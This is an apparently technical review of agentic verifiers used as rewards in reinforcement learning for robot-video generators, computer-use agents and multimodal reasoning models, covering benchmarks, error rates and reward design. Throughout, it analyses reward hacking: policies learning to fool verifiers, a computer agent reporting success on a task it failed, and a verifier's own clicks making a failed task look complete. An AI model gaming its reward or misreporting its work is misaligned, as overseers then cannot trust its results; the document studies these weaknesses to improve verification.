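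The benchmark has an average of 5.4 questions per video, so one bad video can spoil several answers. If the answers for the same video have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of a single score rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, reports that in some evaluations standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated samples of the same item.

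None of this accounts for variation between training runs. With a different random seed, the same method might have produced a gain of one point or four. The gains for Kairos3.0 and the third model are probably real on this benchmark, but the gain for Cosmos could easily be due to chance.

### What else could have raised the scores

Kairos3.0's score also depends on the size of the generated video. It scored 86.95 at 720×960 pixels and 85.6 at 640×820, the size used in training. Over half of the gain, 1.73 points, therefore appears at the training size, and the remaining 1.35 comes from enlarging the frame after training. Li and colleagues don't show how much the untrained model would gain from the same change.

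Other choices can change scores by about as much as the smaller training gains. In the June experiments, turning on classifier-free guidance, which makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, raised the Domain score from 85.07 to 85.63. Zhou and colleagues gave the untrained Cosmos model 82.7 on robotics, 0.9 points below the starting score that Li and colleagues report. This difference may come from the evaluator or from how the videos were generated, and it is larger than the 0.80 points that Cosmos gained from training.

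Cosmos improved mostly in how its videos looked. Its Quality score, calculated from the Overall scores that Li and colleagues reported in June, rose by 1.86 points, more than twice its Domain gain. They wrote that their method mainly improves the Domain score, which fits Kairos3.0, whose Quality score hardly changed, but not Cosmos.

A more serious problem with the June evaluation is that the verifier used the multimodal model Qwen3.5, and Li and colleagues, for consistency, also used Qwen3.5 to answer the benchmark's questions. If training taught the policy to make clips that Qwen3.5 misreads, the benchmark score could rise along with the reward. The benchmark's questions differ from the verifier's, which offers some protection, but a different evaluator would offer more. PAI-Bench's official evaluator, Qwen3-VL-235B, is from the same family of models.

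The only human check on the Domain score compares whole models. Zhou and colleagues asked participants which of two videos was more physically plausible and converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Across eight video models and the real footage, these ratings correlated with the Domain score at 0.857. That is enough to separate a poor model from a good one, but perhaps not to confirm a gain of three points. MAGI-1-24B and Cosmos-Predict2.5 had Domain scores of 82.4 and 84.9 across all subjects, but almost identical human ratings of 969.3 and 968.5.

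The official evaluator also gave real robot videos only 91.8 out of 100. Real videos can't break the laws of physics, so most of the lost 8.2 points must come from faulty questions or answers. The evaluator samples two frames per second, or about 12 frames from a typical Cosmos clip, so it could easily miss a brief slip of the gripper.

### The same scores in both versions

The Domain scores for Cosmos and Kairos3.0 before and after training are the same in the June and October versions. The scores in a comparison of sampling methods are also the same. But the two versions describe different reward agents and evaluators.

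| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the verifier | 100 generated clips with human labels | 180 clips with automatic labels |
| Main result of that test | 91% agreement | 98.9% judged reasonable |
| Cosmos, Domain score | 83.61 to 84.41 | 83.61 to 84.41 |
| Kairos3.0, Domain score | 83.87 to 86.95 | 83.87 to 86.95 |
| CPS and DynDiff-GRPO, Domain score | 84.03 and 85.63 | 84.03 and 85.63 |

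The June appendices say that the reward service in the earlier set-up ran Qwen3.5-397B on two machines with eight graphics processors each, and that the listed training settings apply to the results for both models. The October paper presents the same scores alongside an agent with a different sequence of checks, new tools and a different reward rule. The scores therefore can't show whether training with the October agent works better than training with the June verifier.

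The rise from 91% to 98.9% doesn't show that either, because the two tests used different clips, labels and measures of success. Li and colleagues could compare the verifiers directly by running the October agent on the 100 clips that people labelled in June.

### Comparing samplers under one agent

Li and colleagues also compared exploration methods, using the same reward agent to train Kairos3.0 in every run. CPS reached a Domain score of 84.03, and DynDiff-GRPO reached 85.63. The October version adds a control that shifts the DynDiff mask so that the extra noise no longer lines up with the motion. This control scored 83.25.

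The shifted mask is a control because it moves the noise but should leave the amount about the same. Shifting the mask lowered the score by 2.38 points, or 22 questions, which suggests that the location of the noise matters. The shifted mask also scored 0.78 points below CPS, though it should have beaten CPS if extra noise were enough by itself.

These differences are close to the benchmark's margin of error. DynDiff-GRPO's lead over CPS is about 15 questions, or roughly one standard error if we treat the scores as independent. The paper gives one score per method, so another set of training runs might reverse the order of CPS and the shifted mask.

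The untrained Kairos3.0 had a Domain score of 83.87, and training it with CPS and the agentic reward added only 0.16 points, or one or two questions. At face value, the agent did little for the Domain score until Li and colleagues combined it with DynDiff-GRPO, which fits their view that a good verifier needs exploration to be useful. However, the comparison is rough because the CPS run used 480×832 pixels and the paper doesn't give the frame size behind the untrained model's score.

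### The two-by-two test

To test whether exploration and verification have to grow together, an experiment needs to vary both. The simplest design has four training runs that are otherwise the same:

| | Passive reward | Agentic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower exploration (CPS) | No matched score | 84.03 |
| Wider exploration (DynDiff-GRPO) | No matched score | 85.63 |

The claim is about whether the benefit of wider exploration depends on the reward. Writing $S$ for the score in each cell, the quantity of interest is

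$$(S_{\text{wide, agentic}}-S_{\text{narrow, agentic}})-(S_{\text{wide, passive}}-S_{\text{narrow, passive}}).$$

Li and colleagues measured the first bracket, which is 1.60 points. If DynDiff-GRPO also added 1.60 points under a passive reward, the result would be zero, and the sampler would be better regardless of the reward. If it instead lost a point because the policy found more flaws to exploit, the result would be 2.60, which would support the claim.

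Li and colleagues' DanceGRPO runs with VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex can't fill the passive column because they have no Domain scores comparable to those in the other two cells. Li and colleagues call for matched online trials.

PAI-Bench may have too few questions to provide the answer. Each cell has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the whole expression has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the scores are independent. Detecting an effect of 1.6 points at two standard errors would require about nine times as many questions. Comparing the runs question by question would reduce that number, but each cell would still need several training runs.

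Counting false positives directly would be easier and closer to the claim. People could watch failed clips from each run without knowing which reward or sampler produced them, and the researchers could check how many had received credit. If the wider sampler led a passive reward to credit 20% of failed clips and the agent to credit 5%, 100 failed clips from each run would be enough to show the difference clearly. Repeating the count during training would also show whether the agent's rate stays at 5% as the policy adapts to the agent.

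## Verifiers that inspect the live environment after a computer task

An agent that works on a computer leaves behind files, settings and open windows that a verifier can inspect. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose outcome could be checked only on the live computer. An agent that reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard had to turn on Do Not Disturb mode in the Ubuntu operating system. It opened the notification panel and tried to click the switch, but the panel closed. The agent reported success, although the next screenshot showed only the desktop.

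The recording doesn't show the final position of the switch. The verifier, VAGEN, looked at the two relevant screenshots and then at the live screen, where an update notification was still showing. It opened the wrong menu, closed it, found the right panel and saw that the switch was off. It confirmed this with several system commands and judged the task a failure with high confidence.

Screenshots can also make a success look like a failure. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly filled in a spreadsheet column with a typed command, but the open window did not refresh. A model that saw only the screenshots rejected the work, while a verifier that opened the file accepted it.

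### What passive verifiers see

Researchers often compare live inspection with three passive verifiers, each named after the training method it comes from. In all three, a multimodal model judges whether the task succeeded. DigiRL's verifier gives the model the instruction and the final screenshot, and DistRL's adds the last two actions. ZeroGUI's gives it the screenshots from the whole run but none of the agent's own text, because text wrongly claiming that the task is finished may mislead the model.

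*ProRe*, by Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), is an earlier verifier that inspects the live system. If the task was to take two photos, it sends a second agent to look for two new photos in the gallery. Dai and colleagues found that such checks are easier than the tasks. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checks and 53.6% of the tasks, averaging 6.2 steps for the checks and 14.7 for the tasks.

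### VAGEN's progression from the recording to the live system

VAGEN starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as it has enough:

1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the final screenshot. The summary keeps what the agent saw and did but leaves out its plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If the outcome is still unclear, it retrieves earlier screenshots that the summary suggests are relevant.
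3. If the recording can't settle the question, it inspects the live system by running commands or code, or by using the mouse and keyboard.

Cui and colleagues tested this on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, using runs by a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. All the verifiers were built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often their verdicts matched human-checked labels.

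| Verifier | Live inspection | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | No | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| DistRL | No | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| ZeroGUI | No | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | Yes | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | When needed | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The human labels matter because the benchmark's own scripts reject some valid solutions. In one task, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted names. Two annotators agreed that 34 of the Claude runs the scripts had marked as failures were successes. Measured against the uncorrected script results, VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's runs was only 83.1%.

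The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that VAGEN marked about 11% of Claude's failed runs as successful, compared with about 25% for ZeroGUI. That is a large improvement, but a policy trained with VAGEN could still find many ways to earn reward for failed runs.

VAGEN's agreement with the scripts on Claude's runs fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when VAGEN had no way to interact with the live system. It fell to 80.5% when VAGEN could use the live system but couldn't retrieve old screenshots, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

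Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, found a similar benefit when a verifier chose among finished attempts, without updating any model's weights. On 600 office-workflow tasks, the chosen attempts passed 37.0% of the time with active inspection and 34.3% without it. The standard deviation across three runs was just under two percentage points.

Live inspection can trade one kind of error for another. When Dai and colleagues added simple probing to a passive judge, accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%, but false positives fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs, while missed successes rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Better planning of the checks and repeated probing later reduced missed successes to 2.6%.

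### How VeriCUA chooses its checks

VAGEN follows written instructions about when to look further. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier to decide what to check and when to stop. Its system combines the Judge, a small multimodal model that is trained, with the Probe, a separate computer agent whose parameters stay frozen.

The Judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if every check is satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, which inspects the live system and returns updated marks with supporting screenshots. The Judge then decides again. It can call the Probe at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time. If the verdict is still uncertain after that, the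 run gets no credit.

In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4, serving as the Judge without special training, had the Probe compare every slide, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. The trained Judge had the Probe look for a slide with no notes. The Probe found one, which was enough to prove failure.

This shortcut works only for failures. To confirm success, the Probe has to look at every slide, and a long presentation could use up its 30 steps. If one slide in a 20-slide presentation has no notes and the Probe opens only five slides at random, it has a 25% chance of finding that slide. A Judge that treated an unsuccessful search as proof of success would produce a false positive the other 75% of the time.

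A good check also specifies where the Probe should look. In another task, the agent had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console. The trained Judge named the menu that contains the setting, and the Probe inspected it in two steps. When the Probe was given only the condition to check, it took nine steps and never found the setting.

Under its written instructions, the Judge must not accept "Done" or "clicked Save" in the action history as proof. But it must accept the Probe's marks unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them, even when the evidence is limited or ambiguous. The Judge will therefore often accept a check that the Probe wrongly marked as satisfied.

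### Why each end state allows one attempt

GRPO can compare several attempts at a computer task because each attempt can start from the same saved state. A verifier, however, starts from the state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state, and two states with identical screenshots can have different files or unsaved edits. The Probe's own clicks also change the state. Wang and colleagues therefore make only one verification attempt per end state, so the Judge has no group of attempts at the same problem to learn from.

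This limit is partly practical. Cui and colleagues note that developers could restore an end state from a snapshot of the virtual machine, but this is slow and takes a lot of storage. Replaying the agent's actions may also work more often than the argument suggests. Shi and colleagues replayed 327 recorded runs three times each and discarded only six as unstable, although hidden details could have differed even when the outcome was stable.

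Wang and colleagues instead compare each attempt with attempts on other end states in the same batch, normalising the rewards as GRPO does within a group. This makes learning noisier than GRPO, since a correct verdict on a hard case may earn less than the average of a batch full of easy ones. It also can't show whether probing was necessary in a particular case, so Wang and colleagues build that into the reward:

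| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The table implies a rule for when to probe. Let $p$ be the chance that the Judge is right from the recording alone, and $q$ the chance that it is right after probing. If every attempt ends in a verdict, the expected rewards are

$$p-0.7(1-p)=1.7p-0.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7q-0.3(1-q)=q-0.3.$$

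Probing increases the Judge's expected reward only when $q>1.7p-0.4$. If the Judge is right 70% of the time from the recording alone, probing has to raise its accuracy above 79%. Once $p$ exceeds about 82%, probing lowers the expected reward even if it would always reveal the truth. The reward therefore trains the Judge to skip an inspection even when its risk of error is almost one in five.

That may be a reasonable tradeoff on ordinary runs, but it creates a weakness when optimisation shifts the policy's behaviour. If a policy learns to end failed attempts with convincing screenshots, it also makes the Judge less likely to inspect the system. The reward also penalises false positives and missed successes equally, although only false positives reinforce cheating.

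### Agreement on familiar and new environments

Wang and colleagues first trained the Judge to imitate about 1,270 verification records from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 280 tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. For testing, they used 414 new runs from OSWorld, 100 from the phone benchmark MobileWorld and 100 from the web benchmark WebArena-Verified. The Judge had no training on phone or web tasks. The table shows how often each verifier agreed with the benchmarks' scripts.

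| Verifier | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL, 4B | 61.78% | 68.00% | 57.75% | 62.51% |
| DigiRL, 4B | 63.71% | 68.25% | 57.75% | 63.24% |
| ZeroGUI, 4B | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% | 65.17% |
| Untrained Judge, 4B | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Untrained Judge, GPT-5.4 | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| VeriCUA-4B | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

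("4B" means that the underlying model has four billion parameters.)

Untrained Judges from the 4B model to GPT-5.4 averaged between 68% and 70%, and showing the larger models examples of good checks made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checking strategy matters more than model size. The results for each benchmark support a narrower claim, because on OSWorld GPT-5.4 matched the trained 4B Judge almost exactly without any training. Its average was lower because it did worse on phone and web tasks, where even the untrained 4B model beat it.

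The fairest test of transfer compares the 4B Judge before and after training. It improved by 8.27 points on OSWorld, 4.00 on MobileWorld and 1.25 on WebArena-Verified. The last two environments were new to the Judge, and with 100 runs in each, those gains amount to about four runs and one run. The gain on phone tasks is encouraging, but the gain on web tasks is too small to count as evidence of transfer. The Judge's agreement on web tasks is 62.75%, so it would give the wrong reward on more than a third of them.

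Training improved a 1B Judge by 16.75 points on phone tasks and 21.75 points on web tasks. Before training, however, it agreed with the web scripts only 40.5% of the time, worse than random guessing. Unresolved and unreadable answers count as wrong, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish with a valid verdict.

The trained 4B Judge also used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens per verdict than GPT-5.4 did when given examples, depending on the benchmark. These figures exclude the Judge's own tokens, but a 4B model is much cheaper to run than GPT-5.4.

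Other experiments on OSWorld show where the improvement came from:

- Imitation raised agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 82.00%, so more than two thirds of the gain came from imitation.
- With no calls to the Probe allowed, the trained Judge's agreement was 74.09%. Most of the increase to 82.00% came from the first call.
- Replacing the 35B Probe with a 9B or 4B one changed agreement by less than a point.

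The test runs came from five computer agents, two of which were not used in training the Judge, so the experiment covers two kinds of distribution shift, new environments and outputs from other models. But Wang and colleagues kept only runs that ended the same way in six replays, which excludes the fragile end states that motivated the one-attempt rule.

Cui and colleagues' system also ran on the 4B model in this comparison and scored only 65.34% on OSWorld, so the underlying model matters a great deal for a verifier that relies on instructions. The ranking of the passive verifiers also changes between studies. ZeroGUI clearly beat DistRL here and in the VAGEN tests, but DistRL scored higher in Shi and colleagues' tests, with 78.8% to ZeroGUI's 67.6%.

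### Training a computer agent on the verdicts

Wang and colleagues then froze the verifier and used it as the reward for training a 4B computer agent with GRPO on 206 OSWorld tasks, each involving a single application. They held out 74 tasks that require several applications. Their measure, Pass@4, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in four tries. The benchmark's scripts determine success, so the verifier does not grade its own results. Converted into numbers of tasks, the results are:

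| Reward used in training | Training tasks solved (of 206) | Held-out tasks solved (of 74) | Total (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| VeriCUA, untrained Judge | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| VeriCUA, trained Judge | 115 | 17 | 132 |

Pass@4 rose by 3.21 points overall, from 43.93% to 47.14%, and by 5.40 points on the held-out tasks, a net gain of four tasks. Even if the agent gained those four and lost none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the trained Judge's lead over the untrained one is also four tasks, out of 280. The ordering is consistent with better rewards training better agents, but the differences are small enough that another set of runs could change it.

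The Judge had probably seen the tasks during training, because its training set contained 280 OSWorld tasks, the same number as the 206 and 74 combined. If they are the same tasks, the Judge had already learned from correct outcomes on every task it later rewarded. The experiment would then provide little evidence about using the verifier where no scripts exist.

Cui and colleagues report a larger effect. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks, and its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward and to 30.5% with ProRe. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained on rewards from a verifier that inspects the environment reached 34.0%, compared with 34.9% for one trained on rewards from the benchmark's scripts. An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough to train on, at least in runs of this length.

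### Whether the verifier stayed reliable during training

Wang and colleagues recorded the verifier's decisions while the computer agent trained and compared them with the scripts' decisions. The robot-video experiments provide less evidence than this. The trained Judge agreed with the scripts 81.4% of the time, against 77.8% for the untrained one. Its lead was 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second. The narrowing could be noise, or an early sign that the policy was adapting to the trained Judge's weaknesses.

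The false-positive rate, the most important number for detecting reward hacking, is missing, but the other figures put a lower limit on false positives. The trained Judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of rollouts. Missed successes account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that and unresolved verdicts for 0.4. If all the remaining errors were false positives, the Judge credited failures in at least 13.6% of all rollouts. If 40% of rollouts succeeded, for example, that would be more than a fifth of the failures.

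Training the Judge may not have reduced this problem. After training, missed successes fell from 10.0% to 4.6% and unresolved verdicts from 1.9% to 0.4%. These two drops could explain most or all of the 3.6-point improvement in agreement. Some of the apparent false positives may be valid solutions that the scripts wrongly rejected, as Cui and colleagues found, so people would need to check a sample.

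The Judge also called the Probe for only 4.28% of rollouts, so more than 95% of the rewards came from the recording alone. On the OSWorld test runs, it must have called the Probe at least 8% of the time, since allowing calls raised agreement by almost eight points. The downstream experiment therefore mainly tests a well-trained passive judge. It involves some optimisation against a frozen verifier, but only in one run and without a count of false positives. Longer runs are a harder test because policies do exploit verifiers in them.

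A separate system with the same name, described in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. Its verifier can abstain when it lacks evidence, and it does not accept the agent's own claim of success as proof. On OSWorld, it credited 13.9% of failed runs as successes, compared with 27.9% for a single-pass judge using the same model. On AndroidWorld, the figures were 7.7% and 15.4%. The verifier reached no decision on about a fifth of runs. These rates count abstentions as failures, so part of the improvement comes from declining to decide.

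### When checking changes the evidence

A verifier that clicks through a live system can change what it is judging. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the task was to hide a video player's controls permanently. The verifier tried to restart the player to check whether the setting would last, but it missed the close button three times and then found the answer in a configuration file. If it had closed the window, it would have changed the state the agent left.

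The size of this effect depends on when researchers record whether a run succeeded. Shi and colleagues ran the benchmark's scripts after each verifier had finished. The scripts counted 171 of the 321 runs as successes after the passive verifiers, but only 152, 157 or 164 after Shi and colleagues' own verifier, depending on its underlying model. They attribute such differences to the verifier's interactions, though imperfect replays may also contribute. Under this method, a verifier that accidentally undoes a success and then reports failure is scored as correct. Wang and colleagues record the outcome before the Probe starts, which is better for training because the reward should reflect what the agent did.

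A verifier could also change the environment in a way that makes a failed task look complete, which would give the agent a new way to cheat. Suppose an agent edits an image but leaves the save dialog open. If the verifier presses Enter to clear the dialog, it saves the file, then finds it and reports success. Reinforcement learning would make leaving the dialog open more common. Nobody has reported a policy learning this, but Shi and colleagues' verifier tried to dismiss a save dialog while inspecting an image, then accepted the task even though the agent had never saved the result.

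Wang and colleagues tell their Probe not to save, edit or delete anything, but the desktop version can use only the mouse and keyboard, so it has to open menus and windows to see anything. Reading a file with a typed command is usually safer. Cui and colleagues also instruct their verifier to stay read-only. They use a second model to enforce the rule and recommend running the verifier in an isolated system with limited permissions. In their tests, accuracy was only slightly lower without the read-only rule, which suggests that harmful changes were uncommon. Dai and colleagues replay the agent's actions on several copies of the phone and inspect each copy separately, so one inspection can't disturb another. However, the verdict depends on the replay reproducing the original end state.

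## Verifiers that choose tools and scoring functions for each answer

A set of training questions may ask for a number in one place and a description in another, and no single check suits both. Some verifiers therefore choose the checks separately for each answer. They read the question and the answer, decide which checks apply, run them and combine the results into one score. (The October agent of Li and colleagues, in contrast, runs the same tools on every robot video.)

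Argos, from Microsoft Research, chooses from a set of scoring functions while the policy trains. AgentV-RL trains a language model to plan its own checks of mathematical solutions. WorldReward uses an agent only to correct the data that a simpler reward model learns from.

### How Argos scores an answer

Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents*, built Argos to train a model that answers questions about images and videos. As it reasons, the policy gives coordinates for the objects it mentions. Asked how many dogs are in a picture, it might place a point on each dog and then answer "four". Argos scores the response in five steps:

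1. A multimodal model reads the question, the correct answer, the policy's whole response and the image. It returns a list of scoring functions to run.
2. One function scores the final answer. The options are an exact match for counts and multiple-choice questions, a 5% tolerance for measurements, and a language model that compares meanings for open questions.
3. Another function scores grounding, which is whether the points lie on the objects they name. For a photograph, a detector finds the named object and a second model traces its outline. A point scores 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and Argos averages the points. For charts and diagrams, which can confuse the detector, a different model locates the object.
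4. An optional function scores the reasoning. It is the probability that a larger model assigns to the policy's answer after reading the question, the image and the policy's reasoning.
5. A fixed formula combines the scores:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{acc}}, & R_{\text{acc}}<\tau\\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A R_{\text{acc}}+w_G R_{\text{ground}}+w_Q R_{\text{reason}}}{w_A+w_G+w_Q}, & R_{\text{acc}}\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

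For videos, a teacher model also judges whether the events that the policy describes happen in the frames it cites.

With the gate in the formula, a wrong answer gets no credit for good grounding. Suppose the weights are 1 for the answer, 1 for grounding and 0.1 for reasoning, and the reasoning score is perfect. A correct answer scores 1 if every point is right and 0.52 if every point is wrong. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, a reward for correctness alone gives no signal, but Argos still gives higher rewards to the well-grounded ones. But if the other answers in the group are wrong, Argos also reinforces a lucky guess with no grounding.

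The selector is agentic only in a limited sense. Under its default instructions, it chooses one of two grounding functions, one of three answer functions, and whether to include a reasoning score, which makes 12 possible combinations. It plans before any function runs, so it can't follow up on a surprising result. Argos also needs the correct answer, so it can't score tasks that have no answer key, such as robot video.

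A policy could exploit weaknesses in the individual scores. Correctly pointing at only one of four dogs gives a grounding score of 1, while pointing at all four and getting one wrong gives 0.75, so the policy can raise its score by mentioning fewer and easier objects. The reasoning score probably rises if the policy states its answer at the end of its reasoning, even if the argument is unsound.

Choosing scoring functions separately for each answer can add noise to the reward. The selector reads each response, so it may request the reasoning score for seven answers to a question and omit it for the eighth. Suppose all eight are correct and perfectly grounded, and each would score 0.8 for reasoning. If the omitted score is left out of the average, seven answers get a reward of 0.99 and the eighth gets 1. After GRPO's normalisation, that 0.01 difference gives the eighth answer an advantage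 of 2.6.

### Training with and without Argos

Tan and colleagues report that models "invariably collapse to ungrounded solutions" during reinforcement learning without online verification, even after fine-tuning on well-grounded examples. To test this, they trained two copies of the same fine-tuned model on a small set of counting questions, one with Argos's reward and the other with a reward only for correct answers. They tested both on 1,500 questions from a different dataset.

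The charts in Microsoft's article about Argos cover 15 training steps. Without Argos, grounding accuracy fell from about 39% to about 10%, and answer accuracy fell from about 54% to 50%. With Argos, grounding accuracy rose to just over 50%. Answer accuracy rose slightly and then stayed roughly flat, although Microsoft describes it as improving steadily.

The large drop in grounding is good evidence that a model can quickly lose a habit it learned by imitation if reinforcement learning doesn't reward it. It is less clear whether the model was hacking its reward, because the charts leave out the reward on the training questions and so don't show it rising as grounding got worse. The four-point loss in answer accuracy may have come from training only on counting questions and then being tested on other kinds. "Invariably" is a strong word for a comparison of two short runs.

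The experiment also doesn't test whether choosing checks for each answer helps. The copy trained with Argos received a grounding reward that the other copy lacked, and a fixed rule that scored grounding on every answer might have worked just as well. If the test measured grounding with the same detectors as the reward, it would also miss any tricks that fool those detectors.

The fully trained model did better than its base model on several other benchmarks. For example, the average success rate on household planning tasks in the EB-Alfred simulator rose from 1.9% to 14.7%. This gain comes from both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Argos contributed to both, because it also filtered the fine-tuning examples, only about 3% of which were usable.

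### The argument for combining imperfect scores

Tan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using several scorers. Suppose each answer has $m$ true qualities, such as accuracy and grounding, and each scorer measures one of them with a random error of typical size $\sigma$. One answer clearly beats another if it is better by at least $\delta$ on every quality. The chance that the weighted total nevertheless ranks the worse answer first is at most

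$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\, m\,\frac{w_{\min}^2}{w_{\max}^2}\right),$$

where $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights. The bound falls as $m$ grows, because independent errors tend to cancel.

With only three scorers, the bound is too loose to be useful. If $\delta=\sigma$ and the weights are 1, 1 and 0.1, it allows a 99% chance of the wrong order. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance would be about 15%, so combining the scores may work much better than the bound guarantees.

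The argument's assumptions are a bigger problem. It assumes that the scorers' errors are independent, but several scorers look at the same image and may misread it in the same way. It also assumes that the average error is the same for every answer. Reward hacking violates this assumption because it depends on particular answers that score too high every time. The argument therefore covers random noise in the scores but not flaws that a policy can learn to exploit.

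The paper then extends the result from pairs of answers to all possible answers. An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other possible answer clearly beats it, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that the highest-scoring answer in a group is Pareto-optimal. The proof has a gap here, which a case with no noise at all exposes. Let $\delta$ be 0.2 and the weights equal, and suppose that only three answers are possible:

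| Answer | Accuracy | Grounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

C clearly beats B, but nothing clearly beats A. If a group contains A and B but not C, B has the higher total score even though A is Pareto-optimal and B isn't. The proof assumes that only noise could cause this. Only the result about pairs remains, and it is a reasonable but modest case for averaging.

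### AgentV-RL checks a solution in both directions

Mathematical solutions can go wrong at any step, so a fixed set of scores is less useful for them. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) have the verifier write its own list of checks in each of two roles. The forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The backward agent starts from the final answer and checks whether that answer meets the conditions in the problem.

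Suppose a problem asks for the positive solution of $x^2-x-6=0$. A student correctly finds the solutions 3 and −2 but answers −2. The forward agent might accept this because the algebra is right, but the backward agent would compare −2 with the word "positive" and reject it.

Each agent plans its checks, works through them over several turns and gives a verdict. It can run Python code up to three times. The verifier's confidence is the average probability that the two agents assign to the word "True" as their verdict.

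The same model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 15,000 example verifications, keeping only those with the right verdict. They then trained it with GRPO on 50,000 more samples, rewarding a right verdict with +1 and a wrong one with −1. In this training, the verifier is the policy, and a fixed model generates the solutions it judges.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct on two sets of mathematics problems.

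| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the method | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement came without Python, which added 1.6 points on MATH500, or eight of the 500 problems. Zhang and colleagues also used the verifier to guide revisions. After one round of its feedback, accuracy on MATH500 reached 84.2%, compared with 80.0% when the original Qwen3-4B gave the feedback.

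These experiments used the verifier to choose among finished answers, guide revisions and, in a smaller test, judge individual answers to coding and general-knowledge questions. They did not train a policy against it, so they do not test it under optimisation-driven shift. Picking the best of 128 answers does put some pressure on a verifier, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that it overrates. AgentV-RL's accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128, while the accuracy of EurusPRM-Stage2, one of the older reward models in the comparison, fell from 36.0% to 31.0%.

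Training puts far more pressure on the verifier than a pool of 128 answers does, because a GRPO run samples many more answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the verifier, the pool has only about a 1% chance of including it.

The verifier's other results suggest this could matter. On HotpotQA, where it used web search to check answers to general-knowledge questions, its verdicts were right only 66% of the time. It is also slow, taking an average of 323 seconds to verify a solution on a processor that handled 128 at a time, compared with 119 seconds for the base model.

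### WorldReward moves the agent's work to before training

*WorldReward* avoids running an agent during reinforcement learning. Its reward model compares two videos on whether they follow the camera commands and how good they look. The agent helps to prepare the examples that this reward model learns from:

1. Eight variants of existing world models generate 50,000 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair start from the same image and follow the same commands.
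2. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares short sections of the videos and explains its choices, for about 100,000 examples.
3. An agent built on GPT-5.5 audits each comparison. It starts with an overview of the frames, opens detailed images of doubtful moments and proposes corrections.
4. People review the examples that the agent has changed.
5. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, learns to reproduce the corrected comparisons and explanations.

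The agent revised 42% of the examples. Two thirds of these revisions changed only the explanation, so the agent changed a preference in about 14% of all examples. Reviewers confirmed 87% of the revisions they checked. They didn't review the examples that the agent left unchanged, so any mistake that both Gemini and the agent missed went into the training data.

The audit improved the reward model's agreement with human judgments. On 760 video pairs, a model trained on Gemini's uncorrected examples agreed with people 68.7% of the time, averaged over camera movement, appearance and motion. The agent's corrections raised this to 75.9%, and human review raised it to 77.3%.

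It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the agent's several rounds of inspection. Much of it may have come from using GPT-5.5, which is a better judge than Gemini on these videos. When judging them directly, GPT-5.5 agreed with people 74.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% for Gemini. Training a reward model on GPT-5.5's direct judgements would show how much the repeated inspection added.

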